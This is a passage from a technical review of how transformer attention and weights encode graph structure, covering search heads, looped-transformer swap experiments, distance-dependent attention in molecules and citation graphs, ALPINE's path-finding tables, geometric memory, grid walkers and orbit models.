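- The backtracking head finds the moves into and out of the current node. Completed trips to a successor and back cancel out, which leaves the node from which the search first arrived. This gets a lower score than an unvisited successor, so the model returns only when it has nowhere new to go.

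Suppose the search in the four-node graph has gone from A to B to D and back to A. The forward head gives the same score to the edges from A to B and from A to C. But B is already in the trace, so the subtraction leaves only C. The attention scores on the edge list match A's successors perfectly, but they don't show which successor the model will choose.

Ma and Sojoudi prove that, with one layer, the product of the number of heads, the vector length and the numerical precision must grow with the square of the number of nodes on dense graphs. Adding a second layer reduces this growth to only slightly faster than the number of nodes. They also construct models with k layers, where k is at least 3, that check before each move whether the goal lies within 1 + 2ᵏ⁻³ steps. The next table compares this formula with the other two.

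| Layers | Backward chaining at one token | Look-ahead before each move | Powers of the adjacency matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 27 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 81 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | 243 |
| 6 | 5 | 9 | 729 |

The numbers in the last column are so much larger partly because that model starts with each node's neighbours already in the node's vector. The look-ahead figures are for models that Ma and Sojoudi built by hand, and their proof about learning covers only the two-layer search.

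That proof assumes a lot. The first layer and everything the second-layer heads copy are fixed in advance, so training adjusts only how queries match keys. The second layer uses linear attention, without a softmax. All training examples are relabelled copies of one graph, in which a short chain leads to a hub and the search visits each of the hub's successors in turn. The starting values must also slightly favour matching nodes in two of the four trainable matrices. If all the values start equal, the backtracking head may never become active.

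Under these assumptions, the model learns the search rule for every directed graph with the same number of nodes, including graphs unlike the training graph. Its worst-case loss over all such graphs and all valid traces approaches zero. In an experiment with 16 nodes, the model eventually chose a valid move in all 64,325 test situations, which came from 300 random graphs. Cases where the current node had an edge back to the node the search had come from took about 500 times as long to learn as the rest.

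Saparov and colleagues' models also struggled to predict the next step of a written depth-first search on larger graphs. This is compatible with Ma and Sojoudi's result, because Saparov and colleagues' models had to learn every layer from scratch, while Ma and Sojoudi show that training can find the right matches once the model has the right information to match. Ma and Sojoudi name end-to-end training as the natural next step.

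### Swapping attention weights in looped transformers

Most of the evidence so far concerns where a model attends or what its layers could compute. Looped transformers allow a more direct test of what the weights do, because they apply the same few layers repeatedly. Researchers can test whether those layers take the same step through a graph on every pass.

Attention weights often don't reflect graph structure and one-step dynamics. In *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026) looped a two-layer block on ten-node graphs in which every node has exactly one successor. The prompt listed the edges and asked which node lies a given number of steps (up to eight) from a starting node. Some models moved one node per loop, while others moved two nodes per loop for four loops and then stayed at the answer.

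The number of loops available in training can set how far a model advances in each loop. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, trained looped models to combine long sequences of mathematical operations, a task that does not involve graphs. Models with as many loops as items advanced one item per loop, while models with half as many loops advanced two.

For the causal test, Wu and colleagues froze a trained block and added one extra loop. Before that loop, a learned linear map adjusted the vector at each token. They trained one map to make the loop move one step past the original answer and another to make it move two. In one model, the loop reached the intended target in 99.6% of cases with the first map and 98.2% with the second. Each map handles tokens separately and can't combine edges, so the frozen block still had to use the graph.

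They then ran the block with each map on the same prompt and swapped the second layer's attention weights between the two runs, at all heads and positions. Each run kept its own values. When the one-step run received the two-step run's weights, two-step answers rose from 0.1% to 65.9%. The reverse swap raised one-step answers from 0.5% to 78.5%.

The difference in attention weights between the two runs reflects how far the model is about to move. Edges can't explain it, because both runs had the same prompt and therefore the same graph.

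In a related experiment, Wu and colleagues separated where an attention head reads from what it reads there. In one prompt, the current node is C, and C leads to D. In another, the current node is A, which leads to B, and C leads to E. Copying only the head's attention weights from the first run into the second should make the model look up C in the second graph and answer E. Copying the head's whole output should make it answer D. When they swapped a single head at the answer position, the model answered E in 77.8% of cases with the weights and D in 80.9% with the output. In these runs, the attention weight selects which edge the model looks up, and the value supplies the node at the other end.

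They found the same pattern in Ouro-2.6B, a looped language model they fine-tuned on sentences about a letter passing from person to person. Swapping the attention weights of 16 selected heads gave the predicted answer in 71.1% of cases, and swapping the heads' outputs gave it in 93.8%.

Wu and colleagues chose the three graph models in the swapping experiments because the models' intermediate answers showed both one-step and two-step moves, so the sample was not random. The results varied between models. In one, the two swaps produced the new target only 45% and 61% of the time, so other parts of the model's state also affect the answer.

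Training determines which moves a model can select. In five matched pairs of models, one model received feedback at every loop for advancing one step, while the other received feedback only on the final answer. With a learned map, the models with feedback at every loop moved one step correctly in 100% of cases and two steps in 13.2%. The models with feedback only on the final answer were correct in 66.5% of cases for one step and 50.5% for two.

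## Whether attention weakens with distance

Models that search a graph over several layers often attend to nodes many edges away. Their attention weights could still fall with graph distance on average, which was the second of the four claims about attention. A fair test needs a model in which every node can attend to every other and nothing in the architecture favours nearby nodes. It also helps if the input has no meaningful order, since a preference for recent tokens can look like a decline with graph distance.

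### Attention between atoms

Molecules meet these conditions fairly well. Most neural networks for chemistry start from a graph that joins atoms within a fixed radius of each other. Kreiman, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors*, trained a transformer without such a graph. Its input lists each atom's element and coordinates, plus a few tokens for properties of the whole molecule, such as electric charge. They trained it on OMol25, a large collection of quantum-mechanical calculations, to predict the molecule's energy and the force on each atom. It uses the architecture of the language model Llama 2 without position embeddings. An early stage of training used a causal mask, and the final stage removed it so that every atom could attend to every other.

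Kreiman and colleagues grouped pairs of atoms in unseen molecules by the distance between them and averaged the attention weight in each group. In early layers the average fell roughly as 1/r², where r is the distance, so doubling the distance cut the weight to about a quarter. In later layers it fell roughly as 1/r. The decline was steepest in layers 1 to 9. Beyond about 20 Å (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre) the average levelled off, probably because the data contain few pairs that far apart.

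This is good evidence that attention can learn to weaken with distance, but the measurement uses distance in space, not the number of chemical bonds between atoms. The two can differ, because a long molecule can fold so that two atoms many bonds apart almost touch. But bonded atoms are always close together, so attention that depended only on spatial distance would still weaken somewhat with the number of bonds. A separate test of graph distance would compare pairs of atoms that are equally far apart in space but separated by different numbers of bonds.

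As on graphs, most of the attention can go to distant atoms even when the average weight per atom falls with distance. If atoms fill space evenly, the number at distance r grows as r². Shells of equal thickness then receive the same total attention if the weight per atom falls as 1/r², and outer shells receive more than inner ones if it falls as 1/r.

To test whether the decline depends on an atom's surroundings, Kreiman and colleagues also measured the radius that contains 90% of each atom's attention. They compared it with the atom's median distance to all other atoms, which is larger for isolated atoms. In early layers the radius was nearly the same for crowded and isolated atoms, although individual layers varied more (in layer 4 it ranged from about 2 Å to 15 Å). In later layers it was larger for more isolated atoms. They interpret this as the model adapting its attention range to each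 atom's surroundings.

A fixed rule could produce much of the same growth. Suppose an atom sits at the centre of an evenly filled ball and its weights always follow 1/r². The 90% radius and the median distance are then 0.9 and 0.79 times the ball's radius. Both grow with the ball, so a plot of one against the other would slope upwards even if the rule did not depend on the atom's surroundings. Comparing the weights of crowded and isolated atoms at the same distance would separate the two explanations.

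The smooth decline is an average over heads, and it may not describe any single head well. Some heads depart from it entirely. One head in layer 1 attends almost entirely to the nearest atom, one in layer 8 attends most to atoms about 5 Å away, and one in layer 6 gives more weight to atoms the further away they are.

After layer 9, the atom tokens also place much of their attention on the tokens for the whole molecule and the markers between parts of the input. In the first nine layers, those tokens place more than 60% of their attention on atoms, so they probably collect information that later passes to the atom tokens. Information can travel between distant atoms this way even if the attention weight between them is small.

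### Why graph distance is harder to learn

Coordinates make spatial distance easy to compute. Kreiman and colleagues show that if each atom's vector contains its coordinates and their squared length, a head can produce the score

−σ‖rᵢ − rⱼ‖²

where rᵢ and rⱼ are the positions of the two atoms and σ sets how fast the weight falls. After the softmax, the weights are proportional to exp(−σr²). This falls faster than any power of r, but a weighted sum of several such heads can approximate 1/r, 1/r² or another power over a limited range.

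Graph distance has no such shortcut when a network builds its node vectors from the graph's structure alone, regardless of how the nodes are numbered. *Graph as Point Set* (2024) proves that dot products between such vectors cannot always determine the shortest-path distance. In a ring of 100 unlabelled nodes, for example, every node has the same surroundings and so gets the same vector. An attention head must then give each node a weight of 1/100, whatever its distance. The theorem covers Graphormer, a transformer for graphs, with its distance information removed, but not the maze models described earlier, because those give every cell its own token.

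### Attention graphs

El and colleagues measured how attention varies with graph distance on seven datasets in which a model must classify every node. In Cora and Citeseer, the nodes are scientific papers linked by citations, and the classes are research topics. In Chameleon and Squirrel, the nodes are Wikipedia articles joined by links and classified by monthly traffic. In Cornell, Texas and Wisconsin, they are linked university web pages classified by type. The input for each node describes the words in its text.

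El and colleagues compared four versions of a small transformer. In two, nodes attend only to direct neighbours, with fixed weights in one and learned weights in the other. In the other two, every node can attend to every other, but one version adds a bonus to the scores of nearby nodes. To build an attention graph, they averaged the heads within each layer, multiplied the resulting attention matrices across successive layers and kept the largest weights as edges.

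The table gives results for models with one layer and one head, which need no averaging or multiplication. F1 combines the share of kept pairs that are real edges with the share of real edges that were kept. The chance value is the score expected from picking the same number of pairs at random, calculated from the numbers of nodes and edges.

| Dataset | Edges within one class | F1 by chance | F1, unrestricted | F1, distance bonus | Accuracy, unrestricted | Accuracy, distance bonus |
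|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 81% | 0.14% | 0.13% | 47% | 69% | 85% |
| Citeseer | 74% | 0.08% | 0.22% | 28% | 69% | 75% |
| Chameleon | 24% | 0.70% | 0.76% | 51% | 49% | 57% |
| Squirrel | 22% | 0.80% | 0.07% | 84% | 35% | 40% |
| Cornell | 13% | 0.89% | 0.21% | 57% | 69% | 65% |
| Texas | 11% | 0.97% | 0.61% | 58% | 75% | 77% |
| Wisconsin | 20% | 0.82% | 1.48% | 58% | 81% | 80% |

Unrestricted attention is almost unrelated to the graph's edges. The best score with more heads or layers was still only 3.7%, on Texas. The average weight on a non-neighbour was between 0.55 and 1.28 times the average on a neighbour. In the single-layer models, attention stayed roughly level as the number of steps between nodes grew.

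Certain nodes drew high attention from nearly all the others, regardless of distance. El and colleagues call these reference nodes and hypothesize that the model classifies a node by comparing it with them. Removing the reference nodes would be one way to test this. The pattern resembles the attention sinks found in language models.

The unrestricted models might fail to reflect the graph because they never receive it. Their attention formula has no term for the edges, and the inputs describe only each node's text, so the models could follow the edges only by inferring them from the words. The result therefore shows that classifying these nodes does not lead a model to reconstruct the links between them, but it does not show how a model would use links it was given. The experiments also use models with at most two layers and two heads.

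### Decay that designers build in

The high F1 scores in the table come from models whose designers supplied the distances. *Do Transformers Really Perform Bad for Graph Representation?* (2021) introduced this approach with Graphormer, which adds a term b, based on shortest-path distance, to each attention score before the softmax. This multiplies the attention weight by eᵇ before the row is rescaled. El and colleagues set b to one divided by the distance, which multiplies the weight by 2.7 for a direct neighbour, 1.6 for a node two steps away, and about 1 for a very distant node. If the scores are otherwise equal, attention declines with distance even before training.

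In their models with this bonus, the average weight on non-neighbours was at most 3% of the average within the neighbourhood. A factor of 2.7 can't explain a gap that large. But the neighbourhood average includes each node's weight on itself, and El and colleagues found that nodes in these models attend strongly to themselves. The ratio may therefore reflect nodes' attention to themselves more than their attention to neighbours.

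A mask restricts attention more strictly than a bonus does. In a one-layer model where nodes can attend only to direct neighbours, all the attention falls within one step of each node by construction, so this pattern is not evidence of what the model learned in training. With a second layer, the graph formed by multiplying the layers' attention matrices can also link nodes two steps apart, even though no head attends directly between them.

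Supplying the distances does not always make attention fall with them. In Gowri, Fishman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning developmental dynamics from lineage context*, the nodes are cells in the family tree of a mouse embryo. The researchers can measure the cells alive when they collect the embryo, but not those cells' ancestors. Their transformer fills in the missing states. The attention weight from cell i to cell j is proportional to

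exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√dₖ + γ dᵢⱼ)

The first term is the usual attention score, and dᵢⱼ is the total length of the branches that join the two cells through their most recent common ancestor. Each head in each layer has its own learned γ. A negative γ gives more weight to close relatives, and a positive γ to distant ones. If the match between query and key stays the same, each extra unit of distance multiplies the weight by 0.37 when γ = −1 and by 1.65 when γ = 0.5.

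After training, γ had large negative values in the early layers and positive values only in some heads of layers 3 and 4. The designers specified an exponential effect of distance, but the model learned its direction and strength during training, so the negative values are evidence that close relatives help with this task. γ alone doesn't determine attention, since the match between query and key can strengthen or cancel its effect. The unobserved cells also start as random noise, so the first layer has little besides tree distance to identify their relatives.

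*Deep Generative Models for Phylogenetic Inference with Complex Evolutionary Processes* (2026), which reconstructs evolutionary trees, likewise biases attention by distance in the current tree. For pairs of leaves, it adds a second bias based on the number of positions at which their genetic sequences differ. A small neural network computes this bias separately for each head, so the bias can rise or fall as the number of differences grows, or peak at an intermediate number.

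A model can predict well without built-in locality. Kreiman and colleagues compared a billion-parameter transformer with a graph network that has a fixed cutoff radius, using the same data and about the same training compute. The transformer's average error was lower for energies (118 versus 130 millielectronvolts) but higher for forces (18.4 versus 13.0 millielectronvolts per ångström).

### Local and global updates in a maze model

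The range of attention can also change while a model works on one problem. In *One Model, Two Roles*, Shen, Su and Kyrillidis (2026) trained a four-layer transformer that repeatedly updates two sets of vectors, called L and H. It uses the same weights for both kinds of update. Only L-updates receive the encoded puzzle directly, and the model produces its answer from H. In the maze task, the input is a 30 × 30 grid of wall and open cells, and the model has to mark the path from start to goal.

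Shen and colleagues measured how much attention cells on the solution path give to the four cells that share a side with them, to all eight surrounding cells, and to all 24 other cells in the 5 × 5 square centered on them. They subtracted the H-update figure from the L-update figure and divided by the number of cells. In the last layer, for path cells with no errors beside them, the differences were 0.037, 0.027 and 0.013 per cell. In total, these path cells give about 15 percentage points more of their attention to the four nearest cells in L-updates than in H-updates, and about 31 points more to the 24 cells. The extra weight is about 0.037 for each cell that shares a side, 0.017 for each diagonal cell and 0.006 for each cell in the outer ring.

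Attention was more local in L-updates than in H-updates in all four layers. The model's rotary position embeddings can favour nearby tokens, but both updates use the same embeddings and weights, so the difference must come from the vectors that the layers receive.

The square neighbourhoods include cells regardless of walls, so a wall beside the path counts as near, while the next stretch of corridor may lie outside the square. The measure therefore shows that attention falls with distance on the grid, but it can't show whether attention follows the maze's passages, as the adjacency heads in smaller maze models mostly did.

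Shen and colleagues then changed the attention of five trained models, without retraining them, to see whether the local pattern matters:

| Change to attention | Cells correct | Mazes fully solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.0% | 71.0% |
| L sees only the 5 × 5 square | 93.8% | 1.6% |
| L sees equally many random cells | 84.6% | 0.0% |
| L cannot see the 5 × 5 square | 84.5% | 0.0% |
| L attends evenly to everything | 87.9% | 0.1% |
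| H sees only the 5 × 5 square | 98.6% | 55.4% |
| H cannot see the 5 × 5 square | 98.9% | 68.5% |
| H attends evenly to everything | 98.9% | 67.3% |
| Both attend evenly to everything | 84.3% | 0.0% |

About 84% of cells are correct even when both updates attend evenly, so 84% is a more useful baseline than zero. Accuracy stays well above that when L-updates are restricted to the 5 × 5 square, but not when they are restricted to random cells, so the nearby cells clearly contribute to the computation. However, the model solves almost no mazes with only those cells, so the smaller weights on distant cells are essential too, even though they would look negligible in a plot of average attention against distance.

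For H-updates, only the restriction to nearby cells had a statistically detectable effect on the number of mazes solved, and that effect varied a lot between models. The test was also less disruptive, because Shen and colleagues left the last H-update of each cycle unchanged to avoid affecting the answer directly.

### Which tasks reward local attention

Kreiman and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that the task determines how steeply attention declines with distance. They took real molecular shapes and replaced the true energies with artificial ones, in which each pair of atoms contributes 1/r^α. They trained transformers on three such datasets, with α equal to 1, 2 and 4, and fitted the same kind of curve to the attention weights. Even small models trained on little data produced steeper declines for larger α, although the fitted exponents were not close to α. With more data and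 larger models, the exponents approached α but stayed slightly too low, especially for the steeper curves. The molecules came from the same source and only the energy rule differed, so the difference in attention must come from what the models had to predict.

Local attention should therefore help when the answer is a sum of contributions that shrink with distance, or when near nodes resemble each other. Near nodes resemble each other in citation networks, since papers usually cite others on the same topic. On Cora, El and colleagues' models with access to the edges reached 85%, against 69% for the unrestricted model. Part of that gap reflects the extra information in the edges, regardless of how attention uses it.

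On the university web pages, links mostly join pages of different types, and a page's neighbours are a poor guide to its class. The unrestricted model did somewhat better on Cornell and about equally well on Texas and Wisconsin. These graphs have only 183 to 251 nodes, and the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. Still, the models reached similar accuracy with such different attention patterns, which suggests that favouring neighbours does little to improve accuracy on these tasks.

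Some tasks require information from particular nodes, however distant they are. In a star graph, the correct branch depends on the target at the branch's far end, and a molecule's charge affects atoms throughout the molecule. A model may still begin with local steps, as in graph search, but its later layers have to attend to more distant nodes or to a token that has collected the information.

What counts as near also depends on the task. In Sudoku, two cells constrain each other if they share a row, a column or a 3 × 3 box, so cells at opposite ends of a row are direct neighbours in the constraint graph. When Shen and colleagues trained the same architecture on Sudoku, L-updates again attended more to these neighbours than H-updates did. But preventing the more global H-updates from attending to these neighbours reduced the share of puzzles solved from 55.2% to 0.8%, whereas blocking nearby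 cells in mazes had made little difference.

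## Transition rules stored outside the attention weights

A transformer can predict the next step of a process almost perfectly while its attention favours neither the current state's successors nor nearby states. In that case, the transition rule must be stored elsewhere in the network. In the small example of the walker on a circle, the value matrix came to match the transition matrix, while attention only retrieved the walker's location. The transition rule is also separate from the attention weights in models of larger graphs, grids and planetary orbits.

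### How ALPINE's models choose the next node

In *ALPINE*'s path-finding task, the path A B D through the four-node graph would appear in training as A D A B D, the source and target followed by the path. Wang and colleagues start from how a programmer would solve the task. At each step, the program lists the current node's successors, keeps those that can reach the target, and picks one at random. It needs the graph's adjacency and reachability matrices.

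A transformer with one layer and one head has room for both tables. In the construction that Wang and colleagues give, every position puts essentially all its attention on the target's token. The value matrix contains the reachability matrix, so attending to the target retrieves a list of the nodes that can reach it. The feed-forward layer contains the adjacency matrix and turns the current node into a list of its successors. The model adds the two lists, and the valid next nodes get the highest scores:

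score of node k = F(i, k) + V(t, k)

Here i is the current node, t is the target, F is the feed-forward table and V is the value table. Wang and colleagues prove that such a model can find a valid path for every connected pair with probability arbitrarily close to 1, using vectors that have two more entries than the graph has nodes.

The reachability table is stored in the value matrix, which is part of the attention head, so it is inside the attention layer. But the attention weights would be the same for any other graph, because they always fall on the second token, the target. On the path from s through a, b and c to t, successor mass would be 0 at s, a and b, and 1 at c only because the target is c's successor.

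### What training writes into the two tables

The construction shows that suitable parameters exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. To study training, Wang and colleagues simplify the model further. They fix attention on the target, give every node its own coordinate, and replace the feed-forward layer with a single matrix. This leaves F and V as the only trainable parts. A softmax over the scores gives the probability of each possible next node.

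Their Theorem 3 follows from the slope of the loss. For an entry of F, the slope is

(moves from i to k that the model expects) − (moves from i to k in the training data)

where the first term adds up the model's probabilities over all the times a training path was at i. Gradient descent lowers an entry when its slope is positive and raises it when the slope is negative, which leaves three cases:

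- If no training path ever moves on from i, the slope is zero and the entry never changes.
- If paths do move on from i but never to k, the second term is zero and the slope is always positive, so the entry keeps falling.
- If some path moves from i to k, the slope turns negative once the entry is low enough, so the entry can't fall forever.

F therefore separates the edges in the training paths from everything else. The same argument applies to V, with the target in place of the current node. The entry V(t, k) stays high only if some training path towards t moves into k. Wang and colleagues call this relation observed reachability. It excludes each path's source, because the path starts there and never moves into it.

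An experiment on a ten-node graph shows that F can be complete when V is not. One training set contained only single-edge paths, another added 20% of the longer paths, and a third contained every path. F matched the adjacency matrix in all three cases, but V matched only the reachability shown in each training set. With single-edge paths, the only node that any path to t moves into is t itself, so V held almost no information about which other nodes lead to t.

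### A route that no training path shows

Suppose the training paths are a–b–c, c–d–e and a–f, where f is a dead end. Together they contain every edge on the route from a to e, but no path towards e visits b, so V(e, b) falls during training.

The table gives the scores the other nodes would get for the first move from a towards e if F and V held exact ones and zeros.

| Next node | Edge from a | Seen on a path to e | Score | Score with true reachability |
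|---|---|---|---|---|
| b | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| d | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| e | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| f | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

With true reachability, b alone has the highest score. With observed reachability, it ties with f, which leads nowhere, and with d and e, which a has no edge to. If we scale up the scores until the softmax gives almost no probability to anything below the maximum, the model chooses b a quarter of the time. At b there is another tie, between c, d and e. From c onwards the model follows the correct route, because d is both a successor of c and a node seen on a path to e. The chance of a valid path is 1/4 × 1/3, or 1 in 12.

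Trained tables would not produce exact ties. If the entries of F were larger than those of V, the model would avoid the impossible jumps to d and e, but it would still have no sound basis for ranking b above f.

Wang and colleagues argue that next-token training can't fix this, since the lowest loss comes from copying the frequencies in the training paths, and any extra reachability would move the model away from them. This is convincing for pairs of current node and target that occur in training, but the pair a and e never occurs, so the right answer there would not raise the training loss. A model could raise V(e, b) and cancel the effect at c and d by making F(c, b) and F(d, b) very low, barely raising the loss. Gradient descent doesn't reach this solution in the simplified model because it always pushes V(e, b) down. A network with other parameters might still learn the right answer.

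### Reading the tables from trained models

Wang and colleagues then trained ordinary transformers, with learned node vectors of length 120, on graphs of 100 to 500 nodes. When predicting the path, the one-layer, one-head models put almost all their attention on the target token. This pattern was clearest in the models trained on 100 and 200 nodes, which were more accurate.

To recover F, they passed each node's vector through the feed-forward layer and the output matrix, without any attention. To recover V, they passed the vector through the value matrix first. This method assumes that the feed-forward layer's response to two nodes together is the sum of its responses to each. The cosine similarity between the real and approximate outputs averaged 0.87 to 0.93, so the recovered tables are close but not exact.

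In the displayed portion of F for the 100-node graph, every real edge had a large entry and no other pair did. The match was looser on larger graphs, as expected when vectors of length 120 have to describe more than 120 nodes. In V, observed pairs had high entries, but reachable pairs that were unobserved had about the same average as pairs with no path between them.

Accuracy fell as the graphs grew, barely changed with the number of heads, and improved slightly at most with more layers. Wang and colleagues also grouped the test pairs by how far the source was from a node that appeared on a path to the target in training. The models did well when the source was such a node or had an edge to one. When the source was two or more steps away, accuracy was much lower in most cases, even with six layers and six heads. The pair a and e belongs to the hardest group, since a is three steps from d.

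Another experiment used Blocksworld, a planning problem about stacking blocks. With four blocks, the graph has 73 nodes, one for each arrangement, and its edges are the legal moves. Accuracy was close to 100%, attention again went to the target, and F matched the legal moves almost perfectly. This confirms where the model stores the transitions, but the test set contained none of the harder pairs, so the experiment did not test the limit.

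### Graph structure in the node vectors

Later evidence suggests that Wang and colleagues were too broad in attributing the limit to current transformer architectures as a whole. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) trained models to memorise one large star graph, with paths of equal length from a central root. Some training examples gave a node and asked for an adjacent one, and together these examples covered every edge. Others gave the node at the end of a path and asked for the route from the root. The test used path ends whose full route the model had never seen.

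The first node after the root is the hard one to predict, because the rest of the route follows one edge at a time. Noroozizadeh and colleagues removed the other nodes from the path-finding loss, so training on them could not help the model. On graphs of up to 50,000 nodes, models trained on first-node examples for 75% of the paths predicted the first node on unseen paths with up to 100% accuracy. No training example had connected those first nodes with the ends of those paths. Next-token training fails on the same kind of graph, even a tiny one, when each prompt supplies a new graph.

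Their explanation contrasts two ways to store a graph in parameters. In associative memory, node vectors are arbitrary labels and a separate matrix W records which pairs share an edge:

score of v after u = Φ(u)ᵀ W Φ(v), with W = Σ Φ(u)Φ(v)ᵀ over all edges

where Φ(u) is the vector for node u. If the vectors are at right angles to one another, the score is high for neighbours and zero for everyone else. Finding the start of a ten-edge path then takes ten lookups in a row, and a model that learns only from the final answer gets no signal about the first nine.

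In geometric memory, the node vectors encode the graph. In the simplest version, the score for nodes u and v is the dot product Φ(u)·Φ(v), and nodes on the same path have similar vectors. The model can then find the first node after the root in one comparison step, by picking the root's neighbour whose vector is most similar to that of the path's end.

Their measurements support this. The vectors for the first and last nodes of a path were closer to each other than to those of other paths. This held even when they trained only on edges, and a model trained that way could then learn the path-finding task and solve unseen paths. Models failed at the task when they froze the node vectors at their starting values, which is stronger evidence than the similarity alone because freezing prevents the geometry from forming.

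The same geometry appeared in Mamba, a sequence model without attention, and some of it appeared in a plain three-layer network, so storing it doesn't require attention weights. Unlike the reachable sets that transformers compute from the edges in each prompt, the vectors with this geometry are part of the parameters and stay the same for every input.

Noroozizadeh and colleagues studied a two-layer model with no separate matrix W. Its node vectors settled on the leading eigenvectors of a matrix built from the graph's edges. These directions dominate when an adjacency or transition matrix is repeatedly multiplied by itself. For example, if two directions have eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.3, five steps shrink them to 0.59 and 0.002, so mostly the first remains over long walks. A model that keeps only the leading directions therefore keeps, in effect, the long-range structure, which is why training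 on single edges can arrange nodes that never occur together.

They conjecture that transformers do something similar, mixed with associative memory, but they don't know why. The obvious explanations fail in their experiments. The same networks can store the edges associatively if the node vectors are frozen. On tiny graphs, the associative solution appears within two training steps, while the geometric one takes about a hundred. The geometric solution also isn't much more compact on graphs with about as many edges as nodes.

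The star result only partly weakens *ALPINE*'s conclusion, because it shows that transformers can get past unobserved reachability in at least one setting, not that they usually do. *ALPINE*'s theorem gives every node a fixed, separate coordinate, which rules out geometric memory. In the example above, ignoring direction, b is three edges from e and f is five edges from e, so a geometric arrangement would favour b. But *ALPINE*'s ordinary transformers could learn their node vectors and still had difficulty. One possible reason is that they were trained on edges only in the forward direction, whereas Noroozizadeh and colleagues found it important on large graphs to train on each edge both ways. The star also suits geometric memory unusually well, since every node outside the root belongs to one path. In a general directed graph, a node may lie on routes to many targets, and a plain dot product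 is the same in both directions, so it can't express that a reaches e but e does not reach a.

Similarity between node vectors is not a reliable test for edges either. In some models, neighbours had very different vectors and nodes two steps apart had similar ones. Noroozizadeh and colleagues attribute this pattern to eigenvectors that alternate in sign along a path, but still count it as geometric storage.

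### Uniform attention on a grid

Attention in *ALPINE* selects a meaningful token, but *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) describes models whose first attention layer selects none. A walker starts at the centre of a square grid and makes 20 moves, each left, right, up or down. The model sees up to eight moves and predicts the next one. In the basic version, the walker must end where it started. A second version has two possible endpoints, and a third has obstacles.

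The best prediction depends only on where the walker is and how many moves remain. In the basic version, with the walker at (x, y) after t moves, define

μ = −(x + y)/(20 − t) and ν = −(x − y)/(20 − t)

The probabilities are then ¼(1 + μ)(1 + ν) for right, ¼(1 + μ)(1 − ν) for up, ¼(1 − μ)(1 + ν) for down and ¼(1 − μ)(1 − ν) for left. All are ¼ at the starting point, and the bias towards home grows as the remaining time shrinks.

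To find the walker's position, a model has to add up the moves. The trained models do this by giving every move so far nearly the same attention weight. The head copies a direction code from each move, with left opposite right and up opposite down. Opposite moves cancel in the average, which leaves the walker's position divided by the number of moves, t. The head also copies a code for each place in the sequence, and later layers can work out t from the average of those codes. Without that average, the model could not distinguish (1, 1) after four moves from (2, 2) after eight.

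The table applies the exact rules to three cases with four moves each. An ideal uniform head gives each move a weight of 1/4 in all three cases.

| Moves so far | Version | Position | Right | Up | Left | Down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| right, right, up, left | basic | (1, 1) | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| up, right, right, down | basic | (2, 0) | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| up, right, right, down | obstacles at (1, 0) and (3, 0) | (2, 0) | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

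The last two rows have the same moves and the same attention weights but different transition probabilities, so nobody could tell from those weights which rule the model had learned.

The grid study trained 36 transformers, with one or two layers and one or two heads, and found the uniform pattern in all three versions of the task. Just after the first attention layer, models trained on different versions represented the walker's state very similarly, with similarity scores of 0.95 to 0.97 between most versions, where 1 is a perfect match. After the feed-forward layer, the score dropped sharply, for instance from 0.82 to 0.43 between the basic version and a one-layer model of the obstacle version. The rules for each version therefore enter the computation mainly after attention.

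All 36 models came within 0.015% of the lowest possible prediction loss. The comparison covered every sequence of up to eight moves, weighted by its probability, so it measures how well the models fit the process, not how they would handle longer walks. Recurrent networks, which have no attention, did about equally well on the same tasks, except for some small networks on the obstacle version.

A head with uniform weights does not give more weight to successors or nearby states. The tokens here are moves, so the weights don't directly show attention between places, but if we label each token with the place the walker had just reached, the head gives each visit equal weight. Those places are never far away, but only because the walker has made at most eight moves.

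In the circle model, by contrast, uniform attention prevented the model from learning a deterministic walk, because the tokens were locations and their average did not reveal the current one. Averaging does reveal the current location when the tokens are moves, so whether uniform attention hides the dynamics or helps compute them depends on what the tokens represent.

### Attention windows and the laws of motion

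A planet's orbit follows an exact one-step rule that a model could learn or do without. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on simulated orbits. It predicted trajectories accurately, but when they tested what it tended to learn from new data, they found little sign of Newtonian mechanics. They recovered different laws of gravitation from the model depending on which part of the data they used.

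Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, asked whether a shorter attention window would change this. Newton's law determines acceleration from position, so two successive positions are enough to estimate the next one:

rₙ₊₁ ≈ 2rₙ − rₙ₋₁ − (Δt)² rₙ/|rₙ|³

Here rₙ is the planet's position relative to the sun, Δt is the time step, and the units make the strength of gravity equal to 1. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last one bends the path towards the sun. A model that sees the whole history can instead work out which ellipse the planet is on, as Kepler did, and continue along it without using the force.

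Liu and colleagues first had to fix two other problems. The earlier model divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin an unrelated starting vector. Even after training, a linear readout of position from those vectors was imprecise (R² of about 0.86, where 1 is perfect), so Liu and colleagues gave their models the coordinates directly. Small errors then accumulated when a model generated a long trajectory, so they added random noise to the past positions during training, which taught the models to tolerate imperfect input.

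They then varied the window and trained linear probes to read quantities from the models' internal activations:

| Window | Probe for the force, R² | Probe for the ellipse, R² |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 positions | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

Intermediate windows gave intermediate results. A short window thus pushes the model towards learning a step-by-step law, and a long one towards learning the shape of the whole orbit. The law itself appears in the activations. With a window of two, attention can only fall on the last two positions, so its locality results from the designers' choice of window rather than from training.

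The probes support a difference of degree between the two types of model. An R² of 0.9 is still high, so each type contains a fair amount of information about the other's quantities. Each R² is also the highest found across many places in the network. A probe shows only that a quantity can be read from the activations. To test whether the model uses the force, one could change its representation inside the model and check whether the planet's predicted path bends accordingly.

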